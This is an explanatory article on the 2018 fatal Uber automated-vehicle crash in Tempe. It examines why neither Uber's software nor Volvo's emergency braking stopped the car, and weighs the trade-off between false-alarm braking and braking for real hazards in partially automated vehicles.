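# Disabled Emergency Braking and the Role of Safety Drivers in Partially Automated Vehicles

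## How a supervised automated vehicle divides the work between computer and person

In a supervised automated vehicle, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road, ready to take over. Many new cars work this way when the owner switches on the driver-assistance features. Prototypes of driverless cars also work this way during tests, when the developer pays an employee to sit behind the wheel. This employee is called the safety driver, although accident investigators usually write "vehicle operator" and companies have used titles such as "safety monitor" and "mission specialist". The term "human supervisor" covers both owners and safety drivers, since they have the same basic job.

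Developers have built some of these vehicles so that hard automatic braking is unavailable, or available only within narrow limits, while the computer drives. They did this because immature software sometimes brakes for hazards that do not exist, and because two braking systems in one car can interfere with each other. As a result, the supervisor may be the only one who can stop the car in an emergency. An Uber test vehicle with this arrangement killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact record, to fractions of a second, of what the computer and the person were doing and which brakes could have worked.

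### The driving task and the levels of automation

A driver does four kinds of work at once. She detects what is on and near the road, predicts where it will go, decides what the car should do, and acts through the steering wheel and pedals. Suppose a woman pushing a bicycle steps off a median strip. The driver sees her, expects her to keep walking, decides to slow down and presses the brake. An early mistake affects every later step. If a car's computer wrongly predicts that the woman will stand still, it won't decide to brake for her, however good the brakes are.

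SAE International, a professional body of vehicle engineers, sets out the usual scale for how much of this work a computer does in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (revised September 2026). Level 0 has no driving automation. A Level 1 system supports the driver with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system supports the driver with both together. At both levels, the driver must supervise continually and intervene when needed. From Level 3 upwards, the system itself drives. A Level 3 system works under defined conditions and still needs a person to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also works under defined conditions, but it can keep risk down without a human driver. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

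The preceding edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". It reserves the term automated driving system, or ADS, for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or weather. The level depends on what the designers intend the system and the person to do, not on how the person behaves. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages the car's speed still has the driver's role but is neglecting it.

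Level 2 is the common form of automation on the road in late 2026. Safe Self Drive, an anonymous consumer website and so a weak source, describes it as the mainstream standard for new cars and lists Tesla Autopilot, GM Super Cruise, Ford BlueCruise and Hyundai Highway Driving Assist 2 as examples. It also notes that the industry informally uses "Level 2+", which is not an SAE level, for systems that add automated lane changes, motorway exits or help with city streets. Drivers of such cars do less with their hands and feet but still have to watch the road just as closely. Safety drivers also still ride in some robotaxis, which are taxis that an ADS drives.

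Uber's test vehicle used a different kind of automation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the investigation, the company's ADS performed every part of the driving task on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. It changed lanes, overtook slow vehicles, turned, and stopped at traffic lights and stop signs. Radar, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects around the car. The software then classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", generated possible paths for it, and adjusted the car's motion plan to avoid a conflict. In Tempe, Uber allowed testing by day and night at up to 45 mph, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

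While the ADS was driving without problems, the safety driver did not have to operate the controls. Uber's procedures, as the NTSB describes them, still required her to monitor the road and the ADS, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard. The ADS would disengage immediately if she braked, steered or accelerated. She therefore had to detect, predict and decide alongside the computer, without seeing most of its reasoning, and intervene only when she judged that it was about to make a mistake.

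| Part of the task | Level 2 consumer car | Prototype ADS with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Sensors find the lane and the traffic ahead; the driver must watch for every hazard | Sensors and software cover all road users; the safety driver watches too |
| Predicting | Chiefly the driver | Software forecasts each object's path; the safety driver makes a separate judgement |
| Deciding | The computer sets speed, gap and lane position; the driver answers for everything else | Software plans every manoeuvre; the safety driver decides whether to overrule it |
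| Acting | The computer steers and controls speed; the driver can override | The computer steers, accelerates and brakes; the safety driver can override |

The NTSB judged that Uber intended its ADS to reach Level 4, at which nobody would need to watch the road. The prototype had not reached that level, so its safety on public streets still depended on a person who paid attention throughout, as it does in a Level 2 car. In that practical sense both vehicles are partially automated, although SAE applies the phrase only to Level 2. Evidence about people who supervise one can therefore bear on people who supervise the other, with some allowance for the difference between an owner driving home and an employee working a shift.

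### Emergency braking as a separate system

Production cars often have another kind of automation, which does not change who is driving. A forward collision warning (FCW) system alerts the driver to an imminent collision ahead but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes by itself to prevent the collision or make it less severe. Carmakers usually combine the two. The Volvo that Uber modified came from the factory with City Safety, a package that would first warn the driver and then brake if the driver neither braked nor steered away.

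SAE International excludes both functions from its scale of driving automation. It explains that AEB intervenes only momentarily in a dangerous situation, so it neither performs the driving task on a sustained basis nor relieves the driver of it. A car with AEB and no other automation is Level 0.

An automated driving system (ADS) routinely brakes for red lights, bends and slower traffic, and a hard stop for a pedestrian is an extreme case of the same task. The SAE standard treats avoiding a crash, or reducing its severity, as part of what an ADS does. A finished ADS should therefore be able to make an emergency stop without outside help. A prototype may be unable to do so, either because its software fails to recognise the emergency or because its developers do not yet trust it to brake hard.

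A production car fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) can have two emergency braking functions from two companies, each with its own sensors and rules for when to act. Uber's Volvo had three possible sources of hard braking: Uber's ADS, Volvo's emergency braking system, and the safety driver.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, on the second lap of a test route. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car approached the site at 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The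 safety driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and raised her eyes about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car, which had slowed slightly for an upcoming right turn, struck Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked only afterwards. Herzberg died at the scene, and the safety driver was unhurt. The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause, and named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

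### Two missing protections

Neither of the car's automatic systems braked hard for Herzberg, and they failed to do so for unrelated reasons.

Uber's own ADS could apply the brakes, but the company had capped the force the software could use, made it wait one second after detecting an emergency, and ruled out hard braking that would only reduce the speed of an unavoidable impact. Uber told investigators that it added the one-second wait because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme, unnecessary manoeuvres.

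Volvo's AEB, by contrast, shut down automatically whenever the safety driver engaged the ADS, along with the collision warning and Volvo's other driver-assistance functions. It came back on when a person took over the driving. The stated reason was incompatibility rather than false alarms. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

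Uber could have fixed either problem without fixing the other. It could have kept a cautious ADS and found a way to leave Volvo's AEB running as a backup, or it could have allowed the ADS to brake at full force with Volvo's system still off. The NTSB criticised the ADS design in one finding for precluding emergency braking when a crash had become unavoidable, and in another it criticised the deactivation of Volvo's systems without an equivalent replacement. The agency also recognised that the two omissions compounded each other. The danger of removing one layer of protection depends on what the remaining layers can do, and in some respects Uber's ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it had replaced.

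Much of the public discussion has treated Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's as one system. The confusion goes back to the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which distinguishes the two but does not draw attention to the difference. One paragraph lists City Safety, Volvo's system, among the Volvo functions that Uber's computer control disabled. Further down the same page, the report states that "emergency braking maneuvers are not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. This second passage concerns Uber's software, but a hurried reader who has just learned that the car's emergency braking was disabled will easily take it as the reason Volvo's system was off.

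A Bloomberg story published as Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that Uber had disabled Volvo's AEB to avoid erratic behaviour. MIT Technology Review reported that Uber had disabled "its vehicle's emergency braking system" for the same reason, and that the system would otherwise have reacted about 1.3 seconds before impact. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* went further, attributing the decision at 1.3 seconds to "the Volvo system".

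That cannot be right, because the Volvo system was inactive and its control module recorded no data about its operation on that trip. The laboratory's item includes an estimate that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the 1.3 seconds available. That implies a deceleration of about 6.5 metres per second squared, the same as the threshold the NTSB had given for an emergency manoeuvre in Uber's software. The estimate seems to be for Uber's braking, wrongly attributed to Volvo's system.

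The final report also corrects some details of the preliminary account, which the agency had warned might change. It puts the recognition of the emergency at 1.2 seconds before impact and the braking limit at 7 metres per second squared. It also replaces the statement that the ADS was "not designed to alert the operator". Uber's software gave no alert when it detected the emergency, but sounded one a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. Accounts of the crash that rely on the May 2018 preliminary report often repeat the older versions.

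The confusion matters in practice because it makes two separate problems look like a single switch that Uber should have left on. Turning Volvo's AEB back on required work on radar frequencies and on how the car's brakes handle conflicting commands. Letting the ADS brake hard required enough confidence in the software's perception to accept occasional unnecessary hard stops. With neither in place, only the safety driver could brake hard on Mill Avenue. The NTSB described the driver as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency under Uber's design.

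## How Uber's software decided whether to brake

The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet from her. Even within the cautious braking limits Uber had set, the car could have stopped in less than half that distance. The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. It failed to brake because some of its rules kept it from predicting that she would walk into the car's lane, and others kept it from braking hard once she was there.

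### From a detected object to a predicted path

Uber's software first tracked each object on the road, calculated its speed and heading, and put it in one of four classes, under a priority scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations. It then gave the object a goal, an assumption about where objects of that class usually go. For example, it assumed that a vehicle detected in a travel lane would continue along that lane with the traffic. The software used the goal and the object's earlier positions, which the NTSB calls its tracking history, to generate several possible paths. It reacted to the object only if one of those paths crossed the car's own.

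When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. Those positions are the most useful evidence for predicting the path of a person crossing a road, because a single position can't show that someone is moving sideways.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it had to predict her path from the new class alone, and none of the classes it chose led to a correct prediction. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle to travel along its lane.

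Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That label would have helped, but only if it had lasted. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet further north. Elsewhere, it could still predict from a pedestrian's measured movement that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian while it measured.

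Uber's software could apparently classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. The NTSB's final report implies this ability when it describes how the software might predict a midblock crossing for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* therefore overstates the limitation when it states that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB report's own wording can give that impression, since one passage says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". Her misclassification was probably a separate fault from the missing jaywalking goal. The report doesn't explain the misclassification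 further, beyond remarking that identifying objects is a challenge for any ADS.

Uber had not programmed its software to account for jaywalkers, although it had good reason to expect them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's training course used motorised dummies to teach drivers to scan for pedestrians, including jaywalkers.

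### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the ADS's records. In the table, "label" means how the software classified Herzberg and her bicycle, and "left lane" means the through lane next to the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her for the first time |
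| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her; no tracking history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | New label, history unavailable |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Label holds, so the software uses history and goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static or along the left lane | History unavailable at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | New label, history unavailable |
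| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan fails; emergency recognised; one-second hold begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver steers, which disengages the ADS |

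Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for Herzberg kept her out of the car's lane. It predicted that she would either stand still or travel north alongside the car, but she was walking east across the road. Because none of these predictions included sideways movement, the software could in effect detect that she was crossing only once she was in the car's path.

The software detected Herzberg partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and did not brake, because it had calculated a way to steer past her on the right. The plan treated her as a stationary object, but she was walking from the car's left to its right, into the gap the car would have steered through. The plan remained valid for two more data points and failed at 1.2 seconds.

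The speeds fall in the last rows because the car was slowing for the right turn, as the ADS had planned 3.6 seconds before impact, not because it was reacting to the pedestrian. The ADS planned another, gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, but because of a slight communication delay, the records are unclear on whether the car began it before the safety driver took the wheel.

### The rule for emergencies

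Uber limited its software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which takes about 16 mph off a car's speed every second. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), so braking built up gradually. Under these limits, a car travelling at a steady speed needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum deceleration, which is longer than the ADS had left when it recognised the emergency on Mill Avenue.

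Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. Uber's cap on braking therefore left about a fifth of the available braking unused.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding the collision would take more deceleration or more jerk than these limits allowed. The NTSB sets out what it did next:

1. It suppressed planned braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path. The safety driver could also take over, but the software gave her no alert.
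2. If the hazard was still there and the car could avoid it within both limits, the software braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If the hazard was still there and the car could not avoid it within the limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of the impact.

The software alerted the safety driver only at the end of the one-second hold, although IEEE Spectrum puts the alert at the start. Uber expected her to intervene only if a collision was imminent, and not if the software had misjudged something. During that second, she therefore had to make the same judgement as the software, without knowing that it was making one.

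Steps 2 and 3 repeat a test that the car had already failed. The software treated a situation as an emergency only if the car could not avoid the collision within Uber's limits. A second later, it tested whether the car could avoid the collision within those same limits. In Tempe, the car was by then about 60 feet closer. Unless the hazard had moved away, proved false or left room for a new path, the result could only be worse. At 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping short of Herzberg required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which was above Uber's cap but within the car's ability. After the hold, it required about 46 m/s², far more than any road car can achieve.

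The rule thus withheld hard braking exactly when a collision had become unavoidable within the software's limits, so a small increase in danger could lead to much weaker braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 43.2 mph towards a stationary object. If it brakes at once, as hard as both limits allow, it needs about 39.6 metres to stop. If the object is 40 metres away, there is no emergency under Uber's definition, so the car brakes and stops. If the object is 39 metres away, there is an emergency, so the car continues at the same speed for a second and starts to slow gently when it is less than 20 metres from the object. If "gently" means at 1 to 2 m/s², it hits the object at about 38 to 41 mph. It would have hit the object at about 6 mph if it had braked as hard as the limits allowed from the start.

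Unlike Uber, other designers have treated an unavoidable collision as a reason to brake hard. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated four algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians, all with emergency braking at 9 m/s². One algorithm steered when braking could not prevent the collision, and braked to reduce the collision speed as much as possible when steering could not prevent it either. For two others, one condition for emergency braking was that swerving could no longer prevent the collision. These were models of prototypes, so they do not prove what works on the road, but they show that braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision was an established design option.

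The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre, as the one-second hold did, may be reasonable from a technical perspective, since a developmental system will make errors. It objected more strongly to combining the hold with a policy of not braking to make a crash less severe. Uber's stated concern about false alarms fits the hold better than it fits that policy, because by step 3 the software had already spent a second checking the hazard and still detected it.

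### What braking could still have achieved

The published limits and speeds are enough to estimate how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if it had braked under different rules from the moment it detected the emergency. These estimates are simple calculations from the NTSB's data, but the agency did not make them.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At the recorded speeds, it covered about 22.3 metres between then and the impact. When a car brakes at a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed *v* depends on its initial speed *v₀*:

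v² = v₀² − 2ad

With a deceleration of 7 m/s² from the first instant, this gives an impact speed of 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph.

A jerk limit complicates the calculation, because the deceleration starts at zero and grows. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper on eliminating road accidents without slowing traffic, works out the motion of a car that brakes in this way. For a jerk of *j* and no initial deceleration, the speed and the distance covered after *t* seconds are:

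v = v₀ − jt²/2

x = v₀t − jt³/6

These equations apply until the deceleration reaches its cap, after which the constant-deceleration equation applies. If the deceleration increases at 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds, before the deceleration reaches the cap, and hits Herzberg at about 35 mph.

Converting these speeds into risks requires a curve fitted to real crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024) fitted one in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, using 202 recent US crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. The risk of death in their data reached 10% at 31 mph, 25% at 37 mph and 50% at 42 mph. Their formula also accounts for the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's hood. The last column of the table applies it to a 49-year-old woman and a hood of average height for their sample.

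| Braking after the emergency was recognised | Impact speed | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the slowdown for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph | 31% |
| One-second hold, then 7 m/s² at once | 37 mph | 24% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 16% |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 23 mph | 2% |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph | Under 1% |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops about 1.6 metres short | No impact |

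Braking immediately at the 7 m/s² cap would have slowed the car by about 26 mph. With the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, the car would have slowed by only 8 to 9 mph, so the limit alone removes about two-thirds of the benefit. A reference braking model in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) increases deceleration faster, at 12.65 m/s³. At that rate, with the same 7 m/s² cap, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 26 mph.

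A low jerk limit also requires the software to recognise a hazard sooner. To stop short of Herzberg within its original limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, it could have waited until about 1.7 seconds before the impact.

The one-second hold was at least as harmful, because the car travelled almost 19 of the 22.3 metres during it. Even if deceleration had risen instantly to 7 m/s² after the hold, the impact speed would have fallen only to 37 mph.

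The restrictions overlapped, so lifting only one would have changed almost nothing in Tempe. Without the hold, the car still could not have avoided the collision within the braking limits, so the software still would not have braked hard. If mitigation braking had been allowed but the hold kept, the car would have had 0.2 seconds to brake. Braking that builds at 5 m/s³ reduces speed by well under 1 mph in that time. Raising only the jerk limit would not have helped either, because even immediate braking at 7 m/s² could not have stopped the car in 22.3 metres.

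The calculation makes several simplifications, and they do not all push the same way:

- The jerk-limited figures assume that the car was holding a steady speed at 1.2 seconds. It was in fact already slowing for the turn by about 1 m/s², and crediting it with that head start lowers the 35 mph estimate to about 31 mph.
- Real brakes take time to build pressure, so the rows for instant braking are best cases. A delay of a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6-metre margin in the last row, and the car would touch her at 5 or 6 mph.
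- The distance comes from adding up recorded speeds. The same method puts the car 249 feet from the impact at 3.9 seconds, where the NTSB gives about 243 feet, so it may overstate distances by 2 or 3%.
- Herzberg would have kept walking. A car braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have reached her line about 0.4 seconds later than the real one did. At an ordinary walking pace she would have gone another half-metre or so, perhaps enough to turn a direct hit into a glancing one.

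That later arrival also affects the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's estimate of 24 mph, which is how fast a braking car would have been going at the time of the real collision. The braking car would not yet have reached Herzberg by then, and it would have kept slowing until it did. At the laboratory's rate of deceleration, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

The risks of death are less certain than the speeds. The Volvo was an SUV, and its hood was probably higher than the sample's average. Monfort and Mueller found more serious injuries with taller front ends, and a similar trend for deaths that was not statistically significant. They also note that tall vehicles are more likely to throw pedestrians forward and may then run over them. In Tempe, the car pushed Herzberg underneath it and carried her along, so an average risk curve may understate the danger she faced.

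Published curves also disagree, especially at low speeds. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of collisions in Toronto, cites a meta-analysis that puts the risk of death at 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), while Monfort and Mueller's formula gives less than 1%. Monfort and Mueller compare their curve with an older US one by Tefft, which reaches 10% at 24 mph instead of 31 mph. On Tefft's curve, the 23 mph impact would carry a risk of about 9% instead of 2%. The curves probably differ partly because crash databases tend to overrepresent severe crashes and researchers correct for this in different ways. The order of the rows is the same on all of these curves.

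Survivors of slower impacts can still be badly hurt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out Monfort and Mueller's study, reports in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) that a pedestrian struck at 35 mph has a 67% chance of a serious injury and a 19% chance of dying. At 20 mph, the chances are 18% and 1%.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with different software. The new software removed the hold and braked hard in an emergency even if braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² cap. By the estimate above, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph if the new software had recognised the emergency as late as the old software did.

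Uber first shortened the hold to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed it. The company told investigators that the change had not led to more hard braking from false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. Under the new braking limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph, the old maximum in Tempe. At the lower speed, the software has much more time to resolve a doubtful detection before it has to brake hard.

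The changes to path prediction addressed the earlier part of the failure. The software now kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to stay on while the ADS was driving.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the Mill Avenue crash through a September 2018 version of its software to estimate what difference the changes would have made. The new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and Uber concluded that the car would not have hit her.

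Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had spent months studying, and the new version contained other changes too, so the result cannot show which change mattered or how reliably the software would detect other pedestrians. It does suggest that the sensors had recorded enough information to identify Herzberg in good time. Stopping from 4 seconds away would have required a steady deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², well within the old software's limits, so the emergency rule would not have applied.

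## Why developers hold back hard braking

Driving software sometimes mistakes a road sign or an overpass for an obstacle. Braking hard each time can injure the people inside and surprise the driver behind. A developer who holds back hard braking reduces these needless stops but accepts a higher risk that the car will hit a person or another real obstacle before the software is sure. Uber said its one-second hold was meant to avoid needless braking, and Ford has given much the same reason for a limit in BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system for highways.

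### When a doubtful hazard justifies braking

Suppose the software reports a hazard, and *p* is the probability that the hazard is real and calls for hard braking. *B* is the harm that braking avoids if the hazard is real, and *C* is the harm that braking causes if it is not. The expected benefit of braking is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The benefit is larger when:

p > C / (C + B)

If a false stop does a hundredth of the harm that a true stop avoids, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that the emergency is real, is above about 1%. Real emergencies are so rare that p can be below 1% even after an alarm, in which case the car should not brake.

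In an invented example, a test fleet meets 10 real emergencies in a million miles, and its software detects 9 of them. The software also reports 1,000 emergencies that do not exist, or one every 1,000 miles, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Suppose the software takes one second to check each alarm, and the check removes 95% of the false ones and none of the real ones. About 15% of the remaining alarms are then real. But the check delays braking by a second, during which a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres.

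| Per million miles (invented figures) | Brake at once | Check for one second, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for real emergencies | 9 | 9 |
| False stops | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of stops that are for real emergencies | 0.9% | 15% |
| Harm a true stop must avoid to justify the policy | Over 111 times the harm of a false stop | Over 5.6 times the harm of a false stop |

The last row flatters the check, because a true stop that begins 19 metres later also avoids less harm. Let B₁ be the harm avoided by braking at once and B₂ the harm avoided by braking after the check. Over the million miles, braking at once is worth 9B₁ − 1,000C and checking first is worth 9B₂ − 50C. Checking first is therefore better only if:

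9(B₁ − B₂) < 950C

In other words, the delay in each real emergency must do less harm than about 106 false stops.

In Tempe, the delay would have failed that test unless false stops were very dangerous. By the earlier estimates, braking at 7 m/s² would have cut Elaine Herzberg's risk of death from 31% to under 1% if it had begun immediately, but only to 24% after the delay. If every real emergency were like hers, the check in the example would be worthwhile only if at least about one in every 450 false stops caused a death or equivalent harm. A one-second delay does far less harm when the software detects the hazard early, so a developer who expects early detection can reasonably assign less harm to the delay.

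A safety driver strengthens the case for waiting. She can brake for a real hazard when the software doesn't, but she can do little about a needless hard stop that has already begun. If she would handle a fraction *h* of real emergencies herself, automatic braking avoids only (1 − h)B on average, and the threshold for p rises. In the example, a driver who handles nine in ten emergencies would raise the 111 in the table to 1,111. This is the best argument for Uber's design, but it depends entirely on h. If the driver is looking at her phone, h is close to zero, and she won't make up for the braking the software holds back.

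The same reasoning does not support Uber's policy of not braking hard once a collision was unavoidable, because the software had finished its check by the time that policy applied. In the example, p has risen from under 1% to 15% by then, so braking that only softens the impact is justified if it avoids at least about six times the harm of a false stop.

A car can brake gently while its software checks for a false alarm. If Uber's car had braked at 3 m/s² during the hold and then at 7 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 32 mph instead of 37. Gentle braking for a false alarm is a nuisance, but it is much less likely to hurt anyone than an emergency stop.

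### What false stops cost

Test drivers have been among the people hurt by sudden braking. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch reviewed injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration on test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Drivers suffered sprains, back pain and whiplash, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

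Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes the injuries largely to aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

Some of these stops were false alarms. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* identifies sudden braking as the most common cause of injury and adds that the software was often reacting to debris that did not exist. Other stops were unrelated to hazards, so better obstacle detection would not have prevented them. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly.

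The figures show that C is well above zero, but they are not enough to estimate it. Employers have to report only some injuries to the regulator, so the count is incomplete. A developer would also need to know how many false stops hurt nobody. The 24 injuries would make test driving a dangerous job if they came from 500 false stops, but a false stop would usually be harmless if there were 50,000. Developers can work out the number of false stops from their own driving records.

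A needless stop also endangers whoever is following. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard to a stop, the driver behind avoids a collision only if her gap, measured in seconds, is at least as long as her reaction time. At 43 mph, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 10 metres more space to avoid hitting a car that makes a full emergency stop. If the car in front instead brakes at 7 m/s² for only a second and then releases the brakes, she loses about 7 metres of her 19-metre gap before she reacts. Software that quickly detects a false alarm and releases the brakes therefore makes the error less dangerous, even if it brakes before checking, though the occupants still feel the jolt.

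The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has investigated sudden braking in both robotaxis and consumer cars. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after the company's vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcyclists ran into the back of them. Engadget also mentions a four-year NHTSA investigation into phantom braking by Teslas. A developer that lets its software brake freely therefore risks a federal investigation as well as injuries.

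In a driverless robotaxi, nobody on board can brake, so the software has to make every emergency stop. Waymo compares its driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 44 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, 42% fewer than the benchmark's 76. For crashes at intersections, the reduction was 96%.

Needless stops may explain part of that gap. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Other drivers made most of the serious mistakes, and when a Waymo made one, it was almost always by being too cautious. One had stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. But even a perfectly driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, so front-to-rear crashes would probably fall less than other kinds even without needless stops.

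Waymo's cars brake for themselves and, according to the company's own figures, have fewer rear-end injury crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo's system is far more mature than Uber's was in 2018, but the figures suggest that automated cars can brake for real hazards without causing many rear-end collisions.

### Ford BlueCruise and stationary vehicles

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take both hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on highways the company has approved and mapped. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es operating in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford's concern about false alarms affected what the cars could do.

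Ford's BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed this function not to slow for stationary vehicles (those the sensors have never detected moving) when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford told the NTSB that the system might otherwise mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for them would disrupt surrounding traffic. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from fixed structures. At higher speeds, the car has to react to objects further away, where the software is more likely to select the wrong target.

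According to IoT World Today, NHTSA documents similarly refer to a "potential for false detection of stationary objects at long distances" when the car is travelling above 62 mph. The agency adds that poor lighting may limit the system's performance.

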